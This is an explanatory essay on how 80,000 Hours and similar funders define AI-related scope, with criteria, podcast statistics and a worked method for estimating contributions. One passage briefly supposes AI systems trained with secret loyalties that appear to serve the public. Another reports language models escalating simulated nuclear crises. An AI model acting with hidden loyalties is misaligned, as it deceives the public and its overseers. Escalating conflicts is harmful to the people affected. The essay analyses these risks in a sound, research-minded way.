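# How organisations focused on AI choose their scope: contribution to good AI outcomes or topical link to AI

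## What does an organisation decide when it sets its scope around AI?

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to find out where extra money, labour or research would do the most good. Most of the organisations that practise it belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) is a funder that directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). 80,000 Hours advises people on which careers would help most, Rethink Priorities does research, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement's community. None of them can work on everything, so each has to settle its scope, meaning the range of work it will fund, research, recommend or publish on.

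Some organisations now think AI may matter more than anything else on their lists. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within the next decade. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, uses the term for AI systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. An organisation that accepts this and turns towards AI still has to decide what falls within its scope. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are old concerns with their own experts, but they may affect how AI develops, and AI may affect them. The organisation therefore has to decide whether, for example, a grant for respirators counts.

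### How these organisations compare problems

The usual tool for choosing a cause has three factors, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* lists as importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention and money it gets from others) and tractability (whether more funding would produce significant progress). 80,000 Hours uses the same three factors but calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". As an example of neglectedness, Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times as much research funding.

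All of this concerns the next dollar or the next person, which economists call thinking at the margin. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so a new donor can probably do more elsewhere. The same article turns the factors into ratios that multiply together:

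good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Suppose two problems are equal in scale, and doubling the effort would solve the same share of each. If one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion, an extra $1 million increases funding by 10% for the first and 0.1% for the second, so it does 100 times as much good when spent on the first. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, with little justification.

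The answer also depends on how broadly someone defines a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it. Similarly, scoring "AI risk" as a single problem hides differences within it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as intended, and containing them if they don't), but that only tens of people focus directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power.

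### Why scope is different from ranking

When an organisation sets its scope, it decides which options it will compare and rank. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review likens a philanthropist's chosen programmes to the streetlight in the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because that is where he can see. If the best options are outside the scope, careful ranking within it won't find them.

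An organisation can change its scope without changing its top priority, as 80,000 Hours did in 2025. It has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but for most of that time it also produced material about many other problems. Its 2025 post *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that it would now do "little to no" investigation of careers in areas unrelated to AI. It still recommends working on problems such as factory farming and global health, but does almost no new research on them.

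An organisation could compare every project with every other instead of setting a scope, but hardly any do. To weigh a vaccine trial against an AI policy institute, a researcher needs a cost-effectiveness estimate for each, a way to convert between the two kinds of benefit, and a way to handle moral uncertainty. When Rethink Priorities announced a fund for such comparisons in 2026, it estimated that they had received only 2% of effective altruism's prioritisation resources in 2025. Few people are therefore in a position to notice a mistake about scope, so it may last a long time.

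### Three criteria for AI work

Under a topical criterion, work is in scope if it is about AI. Staff can usually judge this from a proposal's title.

Under an origin criterion, work is in scope if it addresses a harm that AI causes or worsens. People easily confuse this with the topical criterion because the most familiar AI safety work meets both. A study of how AI could speed up the search for malaria drugs meets only the topical criterion, since a parasite causes the harm it addresses. Protective equipment against a pathogen that someone designed with a chatbot's help meets only the origin criterion, because AI worsened the harm but the equipment has nothing to do with AI.

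Under a contribution criterion, work is in scope according to how much it improves AI outcomes, whatever its subject. 80,000 Hours adopted this criterion in 2025, phrasing it as "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Good AI outcomes here means a transition to advanced AI that avoids catastrophe and, on broader readings, also leaves power, values and institutions in a good state. Research into whether digital minds deserve moral consideration is clearly in scope on the broader readings, but might not be if only avoiding catastrophe counts. The improvement also has to be counterfactual, meaning that it would not have happened without the organisation's effort.

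Questions about subject and origin mostly have yes-or-no answers. Contribution is a matter of degree, so an organisation that uses it to set scope must also choose a threshold, and must at least roughly estimate a project's contribution before it can say whether the project is in scope. Setting a scope was supposed to save the work of ranking projects, but these estimates bring some of it back.

Here is how four projects fare:

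| Project | Topical criterion | Origin criterion | Contribution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | In: it studies AI systems | In: AI itself would cause a loss of control | In, but the amount is disputed: companies might do the work anyway |
| A study of chatbots in nuclear planning | In: it tests language models | In: a chatbot's advice could make escalation likelier | Disputed: it helps only if planners or developers act on it |
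| Respirator stockpiles against engineered pandemics | Out: its subject is protective equipment | Disputed: AI may help attackers, but the threat exists without AI | Disputed: respirators limit the damage from an AI-aided attack but leave AI as it is |
| Malaria nets | Out: its subject is a disease | Out: mosquitoes spread malaria without AI | Out: any effect on AI outcomes is remote |

The alignment row is disputed because the contribution of alignment work depends on how hard the problem is, and people disagree about that. Some researchers, often at AI companies, expect firms to deal with the problem in the normal course of building their systems, in which case outside money adds little. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that no solution is realistic under current methods, in which case extra alignment research also adds little. The contribution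 is largest if the problem is solvable but only with a great deal of care. According to 80,000 Hours, most people in AI safety are betting on that middle view.

The chatbot study is easy to classify by subject because researchers have already done several like it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models picked from 27 set options over a simulated 14-day crisis, and every model tended to escalate. These results come from simulations, and a chatbot playing a president is quite different from the software a defence ministry would buy. Such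 studies could contribute substantially to good AI outcomes if they lead officials to change what they buy or how they use it, but they contribute almost nothing if they only reach people who were already worried.

It is hard to decide how much of the benefit of stockpiling respirators to credit to AI outcomes. The favoured design is the elastomeric half-mask, a reusable rubber-like respirator that costs about $20 to $80 according to *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for countering catastrophic pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* recommends that US agencies and recipients of federal preparedness funds have at least one for every critical employee. Respirators filter natural and engineered viruses alike, but 80,000 Hours reports that the latest AI models could already help a nonspecialist who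 wanted to build a bioweapon. Someone who thinks half of the risk from engineered pandemics involves AI might credit half of the stockpile's benefit to AI outcomes, while someone who puts the share at a twentieth will credit far less and may reasonably leave respirators to a biosecurity funder.

### Cause-neutrality, and AI as a means

Malaria nets meet none of the three criteria, yet they are among the best things a donor can buy. 80,000 Hours cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the claim that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, whereas government agencies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save one. Coefficient Giving, which has a large AI programme, has also kept global health in its scope. For 2026, it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It has also announced that any equity resulting from its impact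 investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation.

A wider question behind the three criteria is whether a piece of work does the most good by any route. An organisation is cause-neutral if it has no prior commitment to one problem and will work on whichever allows the most good. The contribution criterion counts only the good that a project does through better AI outcomes, while a cause-neutral comparison also counts the good it does by every other route.

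A cause-neutral organisation can restrict itself to AI. In *Understanding cause-neutrality*, Schubert argues that the key sense of the term is choosing causes on impartial estimates of impact. An organisation can do this, he says, while working on one cause alone, and it doesn't have to spread money over several causes or stay undecided about which is best. A longer treatment from the Centre for Effective Altruism calls this sense "cause-impartiality" and adds that if a few causes have far more impact than the rest, impartial people should perhaps converge on the top one.

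80,000 Hours calculates that cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, leaving future generations aside. Saving that many lives with nets, at $3,000 each, would cost $240 billion, and opportunities to save lives that cheaply would run out long before then. A cause-neutral donor who believes that AI work can achieve the same reduction in risk for much less than $240 billion therefore has a reason to focus on AI. But nobody knows what that reduction would cost, and 80,000 Hours concedes that progress is much harder to verify in AI risk than in global health, and that people disagree radically about what needs doing.

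An organisation that accepts the argument treats AI as an intermediate target, a means to some further goal. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours has defended its focus by saying that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim at. Such a target is useful because "do the most good" gives staff very little help in their day-to-day work. The risk is that they forget why they chose it. Using an impartial method doesn't guarantee impartiality either. The Centre for Effective Altruism's article notes that people can apply the three-factor framework in a way that favours the cause they already like. A fair sign of cause-neutrality is whether the organisation would leave AI if the evidence no longer supported that focus. 80,000 Hours says that it aims to be prepared to change its plans and intends to identify warning signs in advance, though it also sets a reasonably high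 threshold for changing course.

### What hangs on the choice

The first effect is on the people who ask for help. Suppose an adviser sees a machine-learning student, an engineer who designs respirators and a malaria epidemiologist. Under a topical criterion, only the student gets much of the adviser's time. A contribution criterion might include the engineer, depending on how the adviser settles the disputed cell in the table. The epidemiologist gets little time under any of the three criteria, however good her work is. A commenter on the forum post announcing 80,000 Hours' change worried that promising people like the epidemiologist, and newcomers who had not yet picked a field, would find it harder to reach non-AI work, some of which might be essential in a world with AGI.

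Whole fields can lose support too. 80,000 Hours said that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected and invited others to fill the gap, for instance with careers advice on biosecurity or nuclear security where these don't intersect with AI. By the logic of the three factors, the loss could partly correct itself, because a field that loses one supporter becomes a better choice for the next. But another organisation has to step in, and a newcomer starts without the audience and trust that the commenter credited to 80,000 Hours after thirteen years of work.

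## What did 80,000 Hours decide, and how has it applied the decision?

On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours since January 2024, announced that staff would focus their proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Existing articles and podcast episodes would stay online. The announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), and a nearly identical statement went up on the 80,000 Hours website in April.

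80,000 Hours said that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms around AI, so people could still influence them, and an organisation that helps people change careers could get more people to try. 80,000 Hours also gave a more practical reason, which was that its staff didn't have enough capacity to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first. An organisation with the same beliefs and twice as many writers might have kept more of its old subjects.

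In the forum version of its announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible, citing evidence that included forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus and the views of insiders at leading AI companies. One commenter objected that the Metaculus question doesn't test for AGI as most people understand it, because an AI system could satisfy it by passing a few tests and assembling a complicated model car, without being able to do anyone's whole job. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the team had included it mainly to show how far timelines had moved. 80,000 Hours also described its new strategy as a bet that might not succeed.

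### The question for new work

Staff now ask of any possible new project, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" instead of "How AI-related is it?" 80,000 Hours acknowledged that many cases would be judgement calls. A podcast guest who says little about AI might attract a large audience, some of whom will stay for the episodes about AI. General careers advice might help someone get a job in AI safety. The organisation had also recently updated its material on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and it mentioned this as the kind of update that could qualify without being directly related to AI.

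For example, 80,000 Hours decided to go ahead with publishing its career guide, a general book about finding a job that does good. The text was nearly ready and the organisation already had a book deal, so finishing it would take little extra effort. Staff also thought the book would reach new readers and get them thinking about their impact, which would help with the narrower goal too. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) gave late May 2026 as the publication date and described two new chapters on AI, covering its effects on the job market and why it is the most pressing issue. Hindustan Times' *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z* later reviewed the book alongside two ordinary careers books, so the guide can probably reach people who would never pick up a book about AI risk.

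The same question applies to people's skills. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, whose writer used to write and edit on religion and medieval history, argues that helping AI go well is a goal rather than a skill set. AI safety organisations also need someone to hire staff, book rooms and arrange health insurance. An event planner would rank low if judged by how AI-related her CV is, but she might contribute more than another researcher to an organisation that already has plenty of them.

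The question doesn't include the word "counterfactual", so it is unclear whether it covers improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose a famous AI researcher gives the podcast an excellent interview, but would otherwise have given the same interview to another show with the same listeners. The interview helps AI go better, but 80,000 Hours has added almost nothing. Its staff clearly understand the difference. The announcement lists thinking on the margin among the ideas that still matter, and the organisation's headhunting service tries to measure its counterfactual effect. It therefore seems fair to read the question as being about improvements that wouldn't have happened without 80,000 Hours. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the headhunting service had run 491 searches for employers since 2023, and that staff knew of 24 placements where these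 had made some difference to whom the employer found. Staff would find it much harder to produce a similar count for an article or an episode.

### Biosecurity and nuclear careers

Another line in the announcement seems to conflict with this. The organisation invited others to offer careers advice on the parts of biosecurity and nuclear security "outside where they intersect with AI". The most natural reading is topical, with biosecurity that involves AI staying in scope and the rest left to others. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours explained that relevant topics include intersections where AI increases the risks in other areas, which is closer to an origin criterion.

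The line is consistent with the question if "intersect" is read broadly, to cover anything with a substantial effect on how AI turns out. The invitation then covers only work that contributes little. The two are also consistent if the line is a default. Staff may expect most nuclear and biological work that doesn't involve AI to contribute little, and so leave it out without assessing each project, but still use the question to spot exceptions. The mirror-life update fits this reading well, and such a default is a reasonable way to save staff time. But outsiders can't predict the exceptions. Someone who wants to start a nuclear careers service needs to know which jobs 80,000 Hours will go on covering, and the announcement states only the default.

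The commenter who worried about access to non-AI work also raised this problem under the forum post. The commenter argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risks need to do their most effective work now, even if they don't accept such short timelines. The same goes for biosecurity experts building defences against pandemics, whether or not they see any link to AI.

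A staff member replied that they mostly agreed. 80,000 Hours had worked on updating its biological and nuclear material in the previous year, and the staff member quoted the new question to show that the strategy didn't rule out such work. They wrote that other work is clearly in scope to the extent that it has "a key role to play" in the risks surrounding a world with rapidly advancing AI.

This is broader than the line about intersections, because a project can have a key role without involving AI. It is also broader than the question itself, because a natural pandemic that struck while companies were developing AGI would be one of the risks surrounding that world even if it made no difference to the AI. But the commenter was defending whole professions, and the reply covers only work that turns out to be key. The staff member gave no example of nuclear work that would qualify.

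Other replies in the discussion were more specific:

- Working out how an indefinite pause in AGI development could happen is in scope, although the staff member who answered thought that campaigning for one would be a bad strategy.
- Preventing a future in which people keep control of AI but lock in terrible values is in scope. A commenter had raised the prospect of factory farming on an astronomical scale.
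- Malaria work is valuable but doesn't help with AI. A commenter had suggested that moral progress before AGI arrives might carry over into the systems, for example through the text that developers train them on. The staff member answered that even if an overwhelming success halved malaria deaths the following year, AGI wouldn't be meaningfully more likely to be aligned, and its training data would be unlikely to reflect better morals.

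The malaria answer directly applies the contribution criterion. The staff member considered a way the work might improve AI and judged the effect too small, and did not rely on malaria being a different subject.

### Why a job listing faces a lower bar than an article

80,000 Hours applied the change to some programmes more than others, because covering non-AI topics displaces much more AI work in some of them. It explained in the announcement that adding non-AGI jobs to its job board barely interferes with finding AGI jobs, whereas each non-AGI article staff write takes the place of an AGI one.

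Listing a job takes staff little time because the employer has already written the description and, for many global health roles, an evaluator such as GiveWell has already judged the organisation. The job board listed about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, and over two years its staff had more than halved the time they needed to run it. Articles take more of a writer's time, and in early 2026 the whole web team had six permanent staff. If, for example, a listing takes ten minutes and an article takes 200 hours, the article uses as much time as 1,200 listings. Writing it means giving up whatever the writer could have achieved by spending those 200 hours on AI.

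80,000 Hours can therefore list a malaria job while declining to write about malaria, without being inconsistent. Staff use the question about AI to decide where to put new effort, and some of what appears on the site doesn't have to pass it. The malaria listing wouldn't pass, but it does good by another route and takes almost no effort.

The job board's staff said on the forum that they were interpreting the new focus broadly. They included biosecurity, nuclear security and even work on building effective altruism, because they thought all of these were important in a world where AGI is close. They raised the bar mostly for roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In those fields they kept posting roles that were easy to find through outside evaluators, but put less staff time into searching for new organisations and assessing borderline roles. 80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes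 will be delivering in the near-term* warned that coverage might get worse in fields without good evaluators. By September 2025, the board's page of organisations had changed from highlighting the best in each problem area to focusing strongly on those that help AGI go well, "including some biosecurity opportunities".

The rule for articles was the strictest. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours wrote of "hugely raising our bar" for topics that aren't relevant to AGI, but in its plans for each programme it went further and said it would need to stop writing new material outside AI safety. It still treated risks in other fields, such as biosecurity, as relevant if AI increases them. The web team's new problem profiles in 2025 covered AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of what they do.

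Advising changed less because the advisers had already favoured people interested in AI for several years. They would still talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI. Each call takes an adviser's time, as each article takes a writer's, so a higher bar is to be expected. In its review, 80,000 Hours reported that a higher bar for applications had reduced the number of calls by about 20%, and that advisers had begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

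The headhunting service already focused on AI and continued to do so. The video programme, which launched its own channel in July 2025, had no older subjects to give up. Its first long video was about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

### How much of the output is about AI

The podcast needed a bigger shift towards AI. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote under the announcement that only around 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI and its potentially transformative effects. She tentatively expected about 80% of episodes to do so over the next two years. She had loved covering invertebrate welfare and global health and was very sad to be doing less of it, but she endorsed the change.

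In its plans for each programme, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 40% of episodes from the previous two years were about AI, compared with 32% for 2024 alone on Rodriguez's figures. The two figures cover different periods, and neither came with a list of episodes. The organisation's review also gives 45 interviews for 2024 instead of 38, so staff may have disagreed about what counts as an episode. Whichever figure is used, 80,000 Hours planned to roughly double the share or more.

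Later output shows whether this happened. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025) has one excerpt from each of the year's episodes, including those from before the announcement. The website's podcast page in spring 2026 shows the six numbered episodes up to 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026). For the most recent months there is the newsletter archive of 80,000 Hours (2026). Sorting all of these by subject gives the following:

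| Output | Items | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main podcast feed, 2024 (Rodriguez's count) | 38 | about 12 | 32% |
| Podcast highlights, 2025 | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Podcast episodes #236 to #241, early 2026 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Newsletter posts, 24 September to 30 November 2026 | 12 | 12 | 100% |

The podcast seems to have done roughly what Rodriguez said it would. In late 2025, the podcast team at 80,000 Hours still expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future, though one member said they worried that the show had become too narrow and repetitive. The newsletter row covers barely two months of a different product, so it isn't evidence that the podcast has gone beyond 80%. There is no official figure for the share of the whole organisation's work that is on AI. In September 2026, the newest entry on 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* was the update for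 the second half of 2025, which breaks down staff by team but doesn't give that share.

All of these shares, including the 80% target, measure how much of the output is about AI. 80,000 Hours told its staff to stop asking whether individual pieces of work are about AI, but topic is far easier to count than contribution to good AI outcomes. The five non-AI items in the 2025 highlights include an interview about defending against the worst biological risks, but such defences may well make a future with advanced AI safer. Counting the interview would raise that year's share from 77% to 82%.

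Some of 80,000 Hours' work from early 2026 is easier to explain by its contribution to good AI outcomes than by its subject. One podcast essay is about leaked documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to its introduction, the essay was relevant because anyone who wants to govern AI needs to know how far technology companies will do the right thing when it is costly. A new career review recommends working on US election campaigns, partly because who holds power in the US government affects how well it deals with catastrophic risks from AI.

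The exception among the six podcast episodes is an interview about how a ceasefire in Ukraine could lead to a wider European war. Its published description doesn't mention AI. The interview may belong to the 20% or so that the podcast keeps for other subjects. Someone could also argue that a war between great powers would make governments more reckless with AI, though 80,000 Hours didn't make that argument there.

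In February 2026, 80,000 Hours still described its podcast as conversations about the world's most pressing problems. By June, it was describing the show in its tagline as the most important conversations about artificial intelligence.

### Changes to the list, the dates and the strategy

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its ranking of problems and placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top, as its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains. Its main profile on AI risk had mostly been about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. It worries that a company's leaders, a government or an army could use advanced AI to gain extraordinary power and perhaps keep it. They might, for example, train a system with secret loyalties, which appears to serve the public but advances their interests. 80,000 Hours thought that working on this might be even more important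 than working on AI takeover, partly because so few people do it, but acknowledged that the problem could turn out to be less pressing than it looked.

It was also adding articles on emerging challenges that advanced AI "could create or worsen". This is almost exactly an origin criterion, and it suits a list of problems better than a list of projects. Staff can ask whether AI is one of a problem's causes, but they can only ask how much something contributes to good AI outcomes once they have a particular piece of work in mind.

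In the same revision, 80,000 Hours merged its separate entry for nuclear weapons into great-power conflict. It said that nuclear risks are a major component of the most worrying wars between great powers, a reason that doesn't suggest it was pushing out work that isn't about AI. It also removed "meta" entries, such as building effective altruism, from the list because it had always struggled to rank ways of working on problems against the problems themselves.

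The expected date of AGI has moved more than once. Until January 2026, the website version of the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade" and added a footnote saying it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it thought neither period more than 50% likely. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled recording a video about why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published the video, there was another large shift under way, back towards earlier dates.

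80,000 Hours kept its focus on AI throughout, but the date AGI arrives affects which work meets a contribution criterion. A research programme that needs eight years to produce anything useful could contribute a great deal if AGI arrives in 2036 but almost nothing if it arrives in 2028.

The strategy that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 omits the question from 2025 and describes the organisation as focused on existential-scale issues "stemming from the creation of advanced AI", such as misaligned AI systems, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. "Stemming from" refers to where a harm comes from, so this is an origin criterion with a minimum severity. A few lines later, 80,000 Hours says it helps people into roles that "help make advanced AI go well", which is a contribution criterion.

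The two phrases usually lead to the same answer, but not always. A diplomat might try to prevent a war between the United States and China over some matter unrelated to AI. Her work fails the origin criterion because the danger doesn't stem from advanced AI, but it could still do a lot to make AI go well if a war would lead both governments to rush unsafe systems into use. Conversely, a study of AI-enabled bioweapons that repeats what three other groups have done addresses a danger stemming from AI but contributes very little.

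Perhaps 80,000 Hours uses the origin phrase to pick problems and the contribution phrase to pick roles within them. In that case a role has to pass both tests, and the diplomat doesn't qualify. She may qualify if a role only has to help AI go well. The strategy has no rule for such a case, although 80,000 Hours staff were willing in 2025 to include other work that had a key role.

The most recent and most demanding statement is *It's still up to us in 2027*, published on 30 November 2026, in which Rodriguez (2026) asked people working on other important problems to stop and move to AI safety. In the 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours had written that it didn't think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, and Bowerman had told a critic that he certainly didn't want anyone in global health or animal welfare to feel bad about their work. Rodriguez wrote that she used to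 hedge when people asked her whether to switch, because many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture, but that she would no longer do so.

Her argument depends on there being very little time. She thinks AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, by building systems that are smarter than people in every way and nobody can control or switch off. If switching takes three months, someone with a year left has nine months for useful work, and each month of delay removes more than a tenth of that. She recommends influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that can produce results quickly. These recommendations follow a list by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which Rodriguez disclosed is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders.

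This still selects work by its contribution, but a deadline of about a year excludes much of the work that staff had been willing to include. In March 2025, the job board's staff still considered pandemic preparedness relevant to AGI. Rodriguez grouped vaccine design with malaria prevention and ending factory farming, as work that had previously been the best option and that people could return to later. She was appealing to listeners who think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be only a year or two away. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s has more reason to stay with slower work.

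## How can a contribution to good AI outcomes be estimated?

Staff who ask how much a piece of work helps AI go better are asking for a quantity. They usually answer with a judgement, which may be all that a small decision deserves. But the judgement combines several guesses, and colleagues can check them more easily if someone writes each one down. An estimate takes four steps:

1. Name an event that would make AI turn out worse and that the work makes less likely.
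2. Estimate how far the work reduces the probability of that event over a stated period.
3. Estimate how much of the value of a good AI outcome the event would destroy, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
4. Estimate the share of the work that nobody would have done without the organisation.

The contribution is the product of the last three:

contribution = reduction in probability × loss to AI outcomes × counterfactual share

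When work affects several events, its contribution is the sum of one product per event. A product is negative if the work makes that event more likely.

The formula builds on a standard identity in risk analysis, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out: expected loss equals the probability of an event times the average loss if the event happens. The identity assumes that there is no loss when the event doesn't happen. If there is, the analyst has to add it, and this matters here because AI could go badly with or without, say, a pandemic. Let p be the probability of a pandemic, L₁ the average loss to AI outcomes if there is one, and L₀ the average loss if there isn't:

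expected loss = p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀

Reducing p by an amount d lowers the expected loss by d × (L₁ − L₀), so the loss in step 3 is only the extra loss the event causes. If AI outcomes would lose 0.2 of their value on average without a pandemic (L₀) and 0.5 with one (L₁), the loss to use in step 3 is 0.3.

It is also an average over mild and severe versions of the event, and the rare severe ones can account for most of it. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, gives an example from global warming. At the time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought that climate sensitivity (roughly, how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles) was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That left about a one-in-six chance of a higher figure. Ord says a lot of the existential risk from climate change came from that chance,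 which an estimate based only on the middle of the range would have missed.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has three proposals with equal budgets, for pandemic defences, for alignment research and for a minor paper on AI and nuclear weapons. This table uses invented numbers:

| Proposal | Reduction in probability | Loss to AI outcomes | Counterfactual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
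| Pandemic defences | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.00024 |
| Alignment research | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Minor AI-and-nuclear paper | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.000009 |

The funder would normally calculate the first column by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the fraction of that risk the work would remove. If there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic and the defences would prevent one such pandemic in twenty, they would reduce the probability by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. For alignment, the funder could start from Ord's estimate, reported in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), that unaligned AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Research that removed half a percent of that risk would reduce the probability by 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005.

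Pandemic defences and alignment research have almost the same estimated contribution to good AI outcomes, and each contributes more than 25 times as much as the paper. An organisation that chose work by its topical link to AI would include the paper but exclude the pandemic defences.

The comparison depends on the budgets being equal. A minor paper usually costs far less than a stockpile of equipment. If the paper cost a hundredth as much as the defences, it would contribute nearly four times as much per dollar. The funder should then look for more papers like it, though the hundredth paper would surely add less than the first.

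Nobody could defend a precise value for any of these inputs. Suppose the funder is 90% confident that each input is within a factor of three of the truth, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Some of the errors cancel when the inputs are multiplied, so the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about seven (3 to the power of √3) of the truth. The defences could then easily contribute as little as 0.00004 or as much as 0.0016, and the funder can't tell whether they are better than alignment research. But the ratio between two proposals is uncertain by a factor of only about 15, and the estimate for the defences is 27 times the estimate for the paper, so the funder can be fairly confident that the paper is the weaker use of the same budget.

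Estimates this rough are often good enough for setting scope, where staff only need to know whether a project clears a threshold, but they can't rank projects whose estimates are close. The errors also stop cancelling out if they are all in the same direction, as they might be when the person estimating already wants a particular answer.

The loss of 1 for alignment research is a little too high, because even if people keep control of AI, something else could still spoil the outcome, such as a dictator who uses AI to stay in power. If other causes would destroy 0.2 of the value on average, preventing a loss of control saves only the remaining 0.8. Alignment research then contributes 0.0002, slightly less than the defences.

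*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often ignore background risk of this kind. Another mistake is to focus on cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe over the whole future, when the work affects the risk only for some period. For example, respirators that last twenty years reduce the risk for twenty years. Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers a century, so the funder shouldn't compare it with a pandemic risk for the next decade without adjusting one of them to cover the same period. According to Thorstad, correcting these two mistakes and a third, neglecting how populations change, puts the value of reducing existential risk substantially below leading estimates.

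Adding up the losses from several events can also count the same loss more than once. Suppose loss of control and a great-power war each have a probability of 0.2, and either would ruin the outcome completely. How much would eliminating the war help?

- If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Eliminating the war reduces this to 0.2, a saving of 0.16.
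- If they always happen together, the chance of ruin is 0.2 with or without the war, so eliminating it saves nothing.
- If they never happen together, the chance of ruin is 0.4, and eliminating the war saves the full 0.2.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of unsigned notes on Ord's book, describes a robustness check that the book recommends. The analyst assumes the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and sees how much the answer changes.

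### Does a pandemic count as AI going badly?

The result for pandemic defences depends heavily on the loss of 0.3. With a loss of 0.05, the contribution falls to 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.00004, a sixth of the earlier figure, even though the defences would save the same number of lives.

Both figures could be reasonable. Someone who uses 0.3 may think that if AI helps a terrorist cause a pandemic, the deaths are themselves a bad AI outcome. Someone who uses 0.05 may count only the pandemic's effects on the development of AI. For instance, a government might suspend its safety testing during the emergency, or hand important decisions to unreliable AI systems because too many officials were ill.

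On the broader view, the 0.3 consists of 0.05 for the effect on AI development and 0.25 for the direct harm. But the defences also work against pandemics in which AI played no part, and the 0.25 shouldn't apply to those. If s is the share of the prevented risk that involves AI, the loss becomes 0.05 + 0.25 × s. The results are:

| Share of prevented pandemic risk that involves AI | Loss to AI outcomes | Contribution |
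|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 0.00024 |
| Half | 0.175 | 0.00014 |
| A twentieth | 0.0625 | 0.00005 |
| None, or direct harm not counted | 0.05 | 0.00004 |

So people who agree about how well the defences work can still give estimates of the defences' contribution to AI outcomes that differ by a factor of six. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how much AI helps attackers, and some is about what the organisation means by "AI outcomes".

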